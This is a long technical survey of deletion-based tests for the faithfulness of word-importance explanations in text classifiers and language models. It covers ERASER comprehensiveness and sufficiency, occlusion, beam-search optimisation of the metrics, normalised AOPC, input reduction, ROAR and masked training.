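Random highlights provide a point of comparison. These are some of the benchmark's own results for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM, on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with marked words:

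| Method | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency score | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME does best in every column. On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention preserve the prediction less well than random words do, and the words chosen by gradient do only slightly better than random. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and wanted their leaderboard read as a "results board", so they did not present these results as a verdict on the methods.

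### When the test repeats the method

Occlusion ranks tokens by how much the output drops when each one is removed. A test that removes the top-ranked token and records the drop repeats this calculation, so no method can beat occlusion if the test and occlusion use the same mask.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that occlusion gets the best possible score on two metrics. The first is how often removing a method's top-ranked word flips the decision. The second is the rank correlation between a method's word scores and the drops in the predicted class's probability when each word is removed alone. On sentences from film reviews, occlusion's correlation was exactly 1.000, compared with 0.527 for LIME. Removing occlusion's top word flipped 26.4% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for LIME's. The proof for flips requires two classes, as in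 this experiment, because with three or more, the word whose removal most lowers the predicted class's probability may not be the one whose removal lets another class overtake it. No method could exceed 26.4% here, so in nearly three quarters of the sentences, removing a single word could not change the label.

Minimal sufficient subsets have the same advantage on the sufficiency score. Every subset that SIS returns scores at least τ, so if the test uses the same mask and the same output, the sufficiency score can't exceed p(x) − τ. For the review above, a threshold of 0.85 guarantees a score of 0.05 or better. Masking a single subset doesn't guarantee a good comprehensiveness score, because the review may contain other evidence for the same label. Masking all the subsets SIS returns guarantees only that comprehensiveness is above 0.05 for this review.

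Occlusion's advantage doesn't extend to the whole perturbation curve, because the curve also depends on what happens when several words are missing. In the same experiment, occlusion scored 0.509 on comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.682. LIME learns from copies of the text with many words missing, which is closer to what the curve measures.

### Searching for the best possible score

If a deletion score measures the quality of an explanation, it seems odd to design methods on other grounds and then test them. Zhou and Shah instead searched for the explanation with the highest score, an approach they call solving the metric. They maximized comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency score, averaged over every number of words.

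The sentences averaged 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways. That is too many to test, so a beam search was used instead. It starts with each word ranked as the most important, then repeatedly keeps the 100 best partial rankings and extends each with every remaining word until the whole sentence is ranked. The search can score partial rankings because each term in the average depends only on which words are in the top l.

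| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Even a search that kept only one partial ranking reached a difference of 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already searched for explanations that optimise these two scores, but chose a separate set of words for each length instead of a single ranking.

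Zhou and Shah lean towards seeing the winner of such a search as a good explainer rather than as evidence that the test is useless, and they recommend the search to practitioners. Their main worry was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people optimise for it. For example, the search might have exploited the classifier's odd reaction to a particular fragment. To check, they added random noise to the rankings, which should ruin a score that depends on such accidents. The search's scores fell only slightly faster than those of other methods and stayed the highest. The search also needed to remove the fewest words to flip a decision, 25.2% of the sentence compared with 28.1% for LIME.

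These checks are not fully independent, since they also delete words from the same classifier's input. In a test where the important words were known, the researchers planted sentences that gave away the label in both classes. The search ranked 67% of the planted words at the top and the plain gradient ranked 70% there, although the gradient had the lowest comprehensiveness of any real method.

Zhou and Shah also argue against the test in the same paper. Accuracy on a test set is informative because the classifier has no access to the labels, but an explanation method can compute its own deletion score by running the same network on the same shortened texts. They add that anyone can turn a method into a metric. For example, LIME would get the best score on a metric that measured how close explanations are to LIME's. Few people would accept that as evidence for LIME, but comprehensiveness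 similarly favors the explanation that the beam search finds. They conclude that explanations should also be shown to help with practical tasks, such as finding spurious correlations.

I think the answer depends on what the developer wants to know. If she wants to know which words to delete to change the prediction, the search finds them directly, and any other method's deletion score measures how well it approximates that result. But the search only ranks the words, so she can't learn from it whether the first word matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much. If she wants to know how the classifier reached its output, even a perfect deletion score isn't enough, because deletion scores, like occlusion, depend only on the classifier's outputs.

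### Higher scores from the same explanations

Deletion scores also depend on how the classifier treats shortened texts, which may have little to do with how it treats real ones. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by putting a wrapper around an ordinary BERT classifier. A second BERT network, the case detector, first decides what kind of text has arrived:

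- If it is an ordinary text, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier and returns that classifier's output.
- If it contains only the highlighted words for some label, the wrapper returns a probability of 1 for that label.
- If it is a text without its highlighted words, the wrapper returns a probability of 0 for the label they supported.

The detector can learn this because a text with its highlights cut out, or a bare list of highlights, looks quite different from a normal document. In the worked example, a perfect wrapper would still give the full review 0.90, but it would return 0 without the ten words and 1 with only those words. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.60 to 0.90 and the sufficiency score would fall from 0.05 to −0.10, making the difference between them 1, the highest value possible.

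The results on film reviews came close to this for comprehensiveness. The table gives the sufficiency score with ERASER's sign, so lower is better:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency score, original | Sufficiency score, wrapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
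| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it labels reviews, stayed at 92.4 throughout. Random highlights from the wrapped classifier beat LIME's highlights from the original one on both scores. Hsia and colleagues also keep the explanations of ordinary texts the same. This is easy to accept for attention and random highlights, but LIME runs the network on masked copies of the text, and the detector might catch some of those copies too.

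The scores are arguably correct, since removing the random words does change the wrapped classifier's output by triggering the detector, but they don't help explain why a review got its label. The wrapper shows that a developer could top a leaderboard without improving any explanation. It doesn't show that scores for an ordinary classifier are inflated, because it is a deliberate trick that needs a new detector for each pair of classifier and explanation method. The trick is possible because masked inputs are out of distribution for most classifiers, and one proposed remedy is to retrain on masked text.

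Hsia and colleagues also tried to game EVAL-X, a metric designed to catch explanations that encode the label in their choice of words. EVAL-X gives the highlighted words to a separate model trained on randomly masked text. The researchers found two simple ways of encoding the label that still got optimal scores.

### Why scores from two models can't be compared

Two honest classifiers can also differ in the scores they allow. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with small models whose four inputs are all 1. Two of the models are linear:

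f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The coefficients are the exact contributions, so ranking the inputs by coefficient explains both models perfectly. Removing the inputs of f₁ in that order gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. The average for f₂ is 0.90, which is better only because f₂ relies mostly on one input.

Interactions between inputs make the problem worse. Suppose an "or" model outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is, while an "and" model adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present. For the "or" model, the best order removes x₁ and x₂ first, giving cumulative drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, an average of 0.600. For the "and" model, the worst order removes x₃ and x₄ first, giving cumulative drops of 0.3, 0.3, 1 and 1, an average of 0.650. The worst possible explanation of the "and" model therefore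 scores higher than the best possible explanation of the "or" model.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between the lowest and highest that any order could reach:

normalised score = (score − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

| Model and order | Lowest | Highest | Raw score | Normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Or" model, best order | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1 |
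| "And" model, worst order | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0.650 | 0 |

Real classifiers differ at least as much. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) trained on IMDb, and around 0.8 for BERT trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models. Some did so to argue that a new training method makes a model easier to explain.

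They then tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models. Normalising often changed which models ranked as more faithfully explained. For comprehensiveness, the Kendall's τ between the raw and normalised rankings of models ranged from 0.93 on IMDb down to 0.25 on news articles, where only about 62% of pairs kept their order. The ranking of methods within a model changed much less, with τ between 0.81 and 0.99. This is expected, because the formula only rescales the scores for a single text and model, so the order of methods can change only when scores are averaged over texts. A developer who compares methods on her own classifier can therefore usually skip normalising.

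Computing the limits exactly would require trying every deletion order, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use a beam search inspired by the one above. The search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, and models trained on news needed a beam 200 times as wide as the others. Normalising makes scores comparable across models, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because a normalised score of 1 belongs to the explanation found by optimising the metric itself.

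### Deletion tests on large language models

A language model that writes text has no single predicted class, so a tester has to choose what to measure after deleting part of the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that the test must alter the inputs that the attribution scored and measure the output that the attribution explained. In the paper's experiment, attributions for the next token beat random rankings on 91% of targets when the test removed tokens and on 78% when it added them back. How well the attributions did was only weakly related to whether they added up to the right total.

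The tests also appear under other names. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses "disruption" for the drop in probability after zeroing the top tokens, and measures it on models of up to 32 billion parameters. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) delete whole sentences from the prompt, most important first, and track the probability of the original answer. They use the area under the resulting probability curve, where lower is better.

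Some of the methods the paper tests replace sentences with the same end-of-sequence token as the deletion test, which again raises the worry about circularity. On long questions given to Llama 3 8B, two such methods scored 0.332 and 0.341. A third method, which fills the gaps with words predicted by another model, was close behind at 0.358. Integrated gradients uses the end-of-sequence token as its baseline but did worse, at 0.474, so sharing the test's replacement token does not guarantee a good score. The paper's contribution is to count influence that passes from the prompt through earlier parts of the answer. This improved all 80 deletion scores in its main results, by an average of 11% in one set of experiments and 16% in the other.

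The way a test removes words can affect the result more than the attribution does. *ICE* (2026), which tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, found gaps of up to 44 percentage points between ways of removing or replacing words. It also compared each result with randomised baselines, and 18 of the 56 English set-ups that deleted words were "anti-faithful", which apparently means the highlighted words did worse than random ones.

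A different problem arises when a model can already give the answer without the deleted text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of facts about a person and asked for a biography based only on those facts. They then used several methods to pick the facts behind one sentence of the biography. They removed these facts, had the model write a new biography, and used another network to score, from 0 to 1, whether the new biography still implied the original sentence.

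Removing the facts selected by the researchers' own method still left a score of 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.57 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Removing randomly chosen facts left 0.65 and 0.81. Keeping only the selected facts gave 0.62 and 0.80, so Llama scored just 0.11 higher with those facts alone than with them removed, a surprisingly small difference. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to memory, since the models can write plausible text from what they learned in training.

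That may well be right, but the researchers did not test it separately. Other facts in the prompt could also imply the sentence. The judging network had to choose between "implied" and "contradicted", with no neutral option, so a biography that never mentions the fact could score near 0.5. A second measure in the same study tracks the likelihood of the original sentence, scaled from 0 for an empty prompt to 1 for the full prompt. When simple word matching chose the facts to remove, Llama's score on this measure fell to 0.20, while the judging network still gave 0.54. The researchers prefer the judging network for comparing methods, because likelihoods favour methods that compute their scores from the same likelihoods.

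Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, ran a more tightly controlled test, deleting either a sentence that annotators had marked as evidence for an answer or another sentence of exactly the same length. In 63% to 78% of pairs, neither deletion changed the answer. In those pairs, deleting the evidence sentence lowered the answer's likelihood more than deleting the other sentence only 53.9% of the time, when chance is 50%. A test like comprehensiveness would barely have distinguished the evidence from the other sentences.

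A low comprehensiveness would be correct if the models never used those sentences, but a second comparison shows that they did. Lei and Liu compared the models' scores for every possible next token before and after the deletion. Deleting the evidence sentence changed the pattern of scores more in 82.7% of pairs. The evidence mostly affected how the models ranked the answers they didn't give.

How often memory interferes with deletion tests depends on the questions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods fail when the prompt repeats something the model learned in training. *MemoReason* (2026) compared factual documents with fictitious ones and found a hint that models answer from memory when the document lacks the evidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. On questions about Mexican regulations, *Evidence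 Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) found that accuracy was 97% to 100% with the relevant text and 16% to 36% without it, so memory could not explain most of the correct answers.

Before running a deletion test, a developer can check how much the model's answer depends on the document by asking the question with all the evidence removed. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 with the document and 0.90 without it, even a perfect explanation will probably have a comprehensiveness of only about 0.05. Normalising would rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, but it would also magnify the noise.

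## What goes wrong when the model is shown masked text?

Deletion tests, occlusion and subset searches all run a classifier on text with words missing. Most classifiers are trained only on whole texts, so their training doesn't establish how they should respond to the gaps. Their responses can be very odd, and researchers disagree about whether these responses reflect something about the classifier or only the effect of the gaps.

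### Questions cut down to a word or two

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) examined what happens when supposedly unimportant words are removed. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word whose removal should lower the model's confidence least, as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimate each word's effect with gradient × input, which picked the same words as deleting each one in turn, and use beam search to look for the shortest text that keeps the prediction. Input reduction resembles the backward search in SIS, but it requires only that the prediction stay the same, not that confidence stay above a threshold.

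The experiments tested models that answer questions about a passage (SQuAD), answer questions about an image (VQA), or judge pairs of sentences (SNLI). They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the passage, image or first sentence whole. In one example, a passage explains that Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model correctly answers "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question is reduced to the word "did", the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

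Crowd workers then tried the same tasks with the original or the reduced inputs. The table also covers Feng and colleagues' attempt to fix the problem by fine-tuning the models. The SNLI lengths are averages over all three classes.

| Task | Words left | Words left after the fix | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Human accuracy, reduced after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
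| SQuAD | 2.3 | 5.0 | 81% | 32% | 52% |
| VQA | 2.3 | 2.9 | 76% | 41% | 52% |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 | 2.2 | 76% | 28% | 32% |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 | 2.2 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 | 2.2 | 76% | 61% | 64% |

Human accuracy fell sharply on the reduced inputs, except for neutral pairs, where it was already low. By construction, the models made the same predictions as before, and their confidence was similar. Workers who compared a reduced input with one cut at random to the same length preferred the reduced one only 42% to 62% of the time, so the remaining words looked almost arbitrary to them.

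Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the right label a high probability, but not for being unsure about a meaningless input. Overfitting late in training doesn't seem to be the cause, because they got similar results with versions of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the data.

In one example from Feng and colleagues, a passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removes "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays around 0.9. The question still has all its other words, so the strangeness of the input is a weak explanation for the high confidence. The model may have been ignoring the team's name all along. Feng and colleagues similarly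 attribute the low score for "Broncos" to a failure of the model rather than of the explanation.

Their fix was to fine-tune each model to stay accurate on full inputs and become uncertain on reduced ones, by maximising

Σ log f(y | x) + λ·Σ H(f(· | x̃))

where x is a full input with label y, x̃ is a reduced input, and H is entropy, which is highest when the model considers every answer equally likely. The weight λ balances the two aims. Accuracy on full inputs changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the reduced inputs became longer. For the Tesla question, "spend Astor money on ?" remained instead of "did".

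Longer fragments are easier to understand, but length doesn't account for the whole gain. After fine-tuning, workers preferred the reduced SQuAD questions to randomly shortened ones of the same length 63% of the time, up from 54%. On VQA the preference stayed at 62%. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs brought no improvement, so the models had to train on the particular fragments they had handled badly. The fix is far from complete, since people still answered only about half of the reduced questions correctly.

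### Do the fragments reveal the model or the masking?

In their 2020 work on images, Carter and colleagues found a similar pattern and called it overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They took networks trained to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and used the backward search from SIS to choose the 5% of pixels that best preserved each prediction. They replaced the rest with zeros. They also trained new networks on nothing but these fragments. The table gives accuracy on test images for three network designs:

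| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

On average, the ordinary networks were slightly more confident about the selected fragments than about the full images. Four people who tried to classify such fragments were right 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

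Feng and colleagues call their reduced texts "rubbish examples" and compare them to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. On this view, the model's confidence on a fragment is an artefact of a strange input and doesn't explain the original prediction. Carter and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on meaningless patterns, a faithful explanation has to include them, and methods that favour sensible-looking explanations would hide the fault.

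Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical signals that hold across the data set. Their main evidence is the fourth row of the table, where a new network trained on the fragments did about as well as one trained on full images. It shouldn't have been able to learn from them if they were only a quirk of the first network. Fragments chosen with one network design also worked for training the others.

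This conclusion may be too strong. The search chose pixels to support the class that the first network had predicted from the full image, so the choice of pixels can carry that prediction. A new network could learn to recognise which class the pixels had been chosen to support, even if the same pixels would be little help in classifying an image that nobody had searched. Its accuracy would then be close to the first network's, as it is in the table. The comparison with random pixels doesn't rule this out, because a random choice carries no information about the class. To check, one could pick a class at random for each image, select the pixels that best support it, and train a new network to name that class. If the network succeeded, it would be getting the label from the selection.

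The third and fifth rows partly support the other side. Random fragments contain enough information for a retrained network to reach 50% accuracy, but the ordinary networks did no better than chance on them. These networks generally handle masked images badly, and the search picks out exceptions. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and more than 10⁸⁶ possible subsets containing 5% of them, so a search has many chances to find a few that happen to work.

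Evidence on whether fragments transfer between trained networks is mixed. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues infer that different networks learn different signals from the same data. The result is equally consistent with each network reacting to masks in its own accidental way. In text, Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model of another design, and it made the same prediction as the original model on 81.3% of them. Two designs are unlikely to share so many accidental reactions, so these fragments probably reflect patterns in the data. SNLI is known to have patterns that let a model predict many labels from the second sentence alone.

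Both sides agree about what a classifier does with a fragment, but they dispute whether this has anything to do with its behaviour on whole inputs. That can be tested without masks. If "dancing" alone is enough for the label "contradiction", a researcher can count how often ordinary sentence pairs containing "dancing" have that label. A strong association would mean that the model could have learned the pattern in training. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher can change the word in complete, natural sentences. In the football example, replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" gives a normal question with a different answer. If the model's answer is still the Broncos' practice ground, it doesn't depend on which team the question mentions.

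### The influence of the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal explain the problem differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a single trained model, losing information and reacting to an odd input are not separate explanations for a fall in confidence after a deletion, despite the common worry that nobody can tell which is responsible. Their reason is that deleting the words changed that model's prediction, and training on the shortened text would have produced a different model.

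Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random seed that set the initial weights. They call explanations based on such inputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the explanations convey something other than what people take them to convey.

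Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To occlude the only word, a developer replaces it with the mask token. The word's score is its probability of being positive minus the probability the model gives a lone mask, an input it never saw in training. Suppose the model gives "good" 0.85, "fine" 0.60 and the mask 0.50. The two words then score 0.35 and 0.10. If a model trained with another seed gives the mask 0.70, they score 0.15 and −0.10. "Fine" now seems to count against the positive label, although the two models agree about every real word.

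How much this matters probably depends on how many words are missing. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured the accuracy of BERT classifiers on three data sets. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, and deleting about half the words at random, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of that drop is due to lost information, but occluding single words still seems much less risky than LIME. The risk is even greater for SIS and the sufficiency score, which often leave only a few words.

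### Removing words and training again

One remedy is to give a model the chance to learn from inputs with gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the features of every training and test example.
2. Replace the top 10%, for instance, with an uninformative value in all of them.
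3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with larger percentages, and compare the results with those for random rankings.

If a method finds the informative features, accuracy should fall faster than it does when the features go at random.

The case for retraining is clearest when 90% of the pixels are removed at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still there, so the ordinary network failed mainly because the damaged images were unlike those it was trained on.

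Once the networks were retrained, maps from plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random ones at finding informative pixels. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 1,350 networks to compare 18 methods at five levels of removal on three data sets, with five runs each.

They also acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose explanations they are testing, and that it can use evidence the original never used. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "liked", and the original classifier relies only on "great". A faithful explanation highlights only "great". When that word is removed, the retrained network can learn from "liked" and remain accurate, which makes the explanation look worse than it is.

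*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) deals with such redundancy in text by recomputing the explanation at every step. Its procedure, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, explains the new model, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. If the second model relies on "liked", a faithful explanation method will now highlight it, and the next step will mask it.

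They summarise each result as the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method's ranking. A score of 100 means that accuracy falls straight to the level of a fully masked text, and 0 means that the method does no better than random. These are some of the scores for an LSTM and RoBERTa:

| Method | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, RoBERTa | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
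| Gradient, L2 norm | 3.1 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| Gradient × input | 28.4 | 16.9 | −10.7 | 41.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 | −13.9 | 56.7 |

Integrated gradients was the best of the three methods on film reviews with either model, but worse than random on SNLI with the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that developers have to test methods on their own task and model. Even then, Recursive ROAR evaluates a method on a network architecture, averaged over training runs, rather than on the particular classifier a developer is using.

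Retraining also creates a new clue to the correct label, because the explanations that determine which words are masked concern that label. The procedure might mask "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, and a new classifier could then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive. On one question-answering task, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when 60% of the tokens were missing, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to this leak. They argue that the leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is. In the experiment on image fragments, high accuracy was the evidence that the fragments were meaningful, so the same kind of leak would make them look more meaningful than they are.

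A good ROAR score may not require information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps for images and ran ROAR on the results. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the mean score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid patches, which destroy more of an image than scattered pixels do. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random block of the same size left it with 28%. Song and colleagues tested only images. The equivalent in text would be a method that scores better because it removes whole phrases instead of scattered words. This seems plausible because a missing word can often be guessed from its neighbours.

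### Filling the gaps with likely words

Another remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and fills in the hidden word, so that every version of the text is a fairly natural sentence. Input marginalization, a method from 2020, replaces the word with BERT's suggestions and averages the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the probability BERT assigns to that replacement. The word's score is the difference in log-odds between the original output and this average.

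Pham and colleagues show that averaging over BERT's replacements for a hidden word can give predictable words far too low a score, a problem that Balkır and colleagues also ran into. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when it is hidden, so the average consists almost entirely of the original sentence. Suppose that the classifier's probability is 0.95 with "hot" and would drop to 0 with any other word. The average would still be 0.9497, and "hot" would get a score close to zero even though the prediction depends entirely on it. In their experiment, the score for "hot" stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer. Predictable words are common, since BERT predicted the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on their three data sets.

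The original evidence for filling gaps with BERT came from a deletion test that also used BERT to fill the gaps. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, but the ranking reversed when they ran the test with plain deletion. Each method did better under the test that removed words the same way it did. On film reviews, plain occlusion scored 0.424 against 0.473 for gap filling (lower is better) when the test deleted words, and 0.507 against 0.492 when the test filled the gaps.

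ROAR, which avoids that bias, showed no advantage for gap filling. After retraining without the top 10% of words, accuracy was 74.6% for plain occlusion and 76.2% for input marginalization, a small but statistically significant difference in favour of plain occlusion. The other differences were not significant. Gap filling helped LIME slightly but consistently under ROAR. That fits the accuracy figures above, since LIME removes so many words that there is far more text to restore.

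Hase and colleagues compared gap filling with four simpler ways of removing tokens. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and treated higher accuracy as a sign that the input was closer to the model's training data. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or stopped the transformer's attention from using the removed positions. It was up to 10 points lower with zero vectors and regularly more than 10 points lower with gap filling.

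Accuracy is a questionable measure of how unfamiliar the filled-in text is to the classifier. If BERT fills "The film was ___" with "terrible", the sentence is normal, but a classifier that labels it negative will be marked wrong if the original said "superb". The low accuracy may therefore mean that filling gaps changes a text's meaning without making the text unfamiliar. Either problem is a reason for developers to be cautious.

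### Training the classifier on masked text

The third remedy is to train the model on texts with missing tokens as well as whole ones. Hase and colleagues call this Counterfactual Training. Each batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on whole texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six data sets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the way the tokens were removed hardly mattered any more.

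Deletion scores often became worse. For a random search that kept the best-scoring set of words it found, comprehensiveness fell from 56 to 32 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −2 to 15 on SNLI. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs can easily make an ordinary model extremely confident, so a search can get good scores by exploiting this. If they are right, some of the high scores in earlier deletion tests reflected this weakness. Integrated gradients, which doesn't search for a high score, improved in sufficiency on all five data sets in their main results, but in comprehensiveness only on SNLI.

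Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train classifiers on both whole and masked texts. Half of each batch stays whole, and in the other half they mask a random share of each text's tokens, from none to all. With RoBERTa on 16 data sets, this didn't reduce average accuracy on whole texts. When they masked every token, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common label, while classifiers trained with masking did about as well as that guess, which is sensible for a text with no words.

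Random gaps may still differ from the gaps that an explanation creates. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues recorded how the network's internal values are distributed on randomly masked texts, then checked whether texts masked according to an explanation fell outside that range. Only the models with masked training passed consistently. Passing means that the test detected no mismatch, which doesn't prove that none exists.

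They then masked tokens in the order given by each method, recomputing it after every step, and measured how much faster accuracy fell than under random masking. The table shows the area between the two curves for short film reviews and for bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task, using scores with or without their signs:

| Method | Film reviews | bAbI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
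| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Occlusion, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search for the best order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Madsen and colleagues find that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful, and attribute this to training the model on masked text. Their table only partly supports this. When the signs of the scores are ignored, occlusion is slightly ahead on film reviews and ties with integrated gradients on bAbI-2. The test also masks tokens, as occlusion does, so it favours occlusion, as any deletion test would. Madsen and colleagues do not compare against ordinary fine-tuning because they regard the measurement as invalid for models that never trained on masks.

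The method has modest drawbacks for a new classifier. Training takes up to about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two of the artificial tasks. The method also relies on a model pretrained with a mask token, which includes BERT and RoBERTa but not GPT-2. If a classifier is already in use, the developer would have to replace it with a newly trained one, and the explanations would describe the replacement instead of the original.

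Masked training may also change which words a classifier relies on. If "San" and "Francisco" always occur together, an ordinary classifier can rely on "San" alone. Training a classifier with "San" often masked encourages it to use "Francisco" as well. Ideally, the classifier's output on a masked text is the average over the possible hidden words, which is what input marginalization tries to compute with BERT. Predictable words would then get low occlusion scores again, but the scores would accurately describe the model because the classifier itself would be inferring the word from its context.

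### Counting only the changes a model trained for

In their August 2026 work on inherently interpretable language models, Madsen and colleagues proposed a definition of faithfulness that covers only the kinds of change a model trained on. They call this condition validity, and ordinary occlusion fails it. The occlusion score for "eastwood" perfectly predicts the effect of masking the word, but it isn't faithful under this definition because the classifier never trained on masked reviews.

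The definition would also settle the dispute over fragments by ruling them out as evidence about any model trained only on whole inputs. That seems too strict as a general rule. If a classifier will be used on damaged or incomplete text, its predictions on text with gaps matter whether or not it was trained on such text. For a developer who wants to know how a classifier handles normal reviews, excluding fragments is a sensible safeguard.

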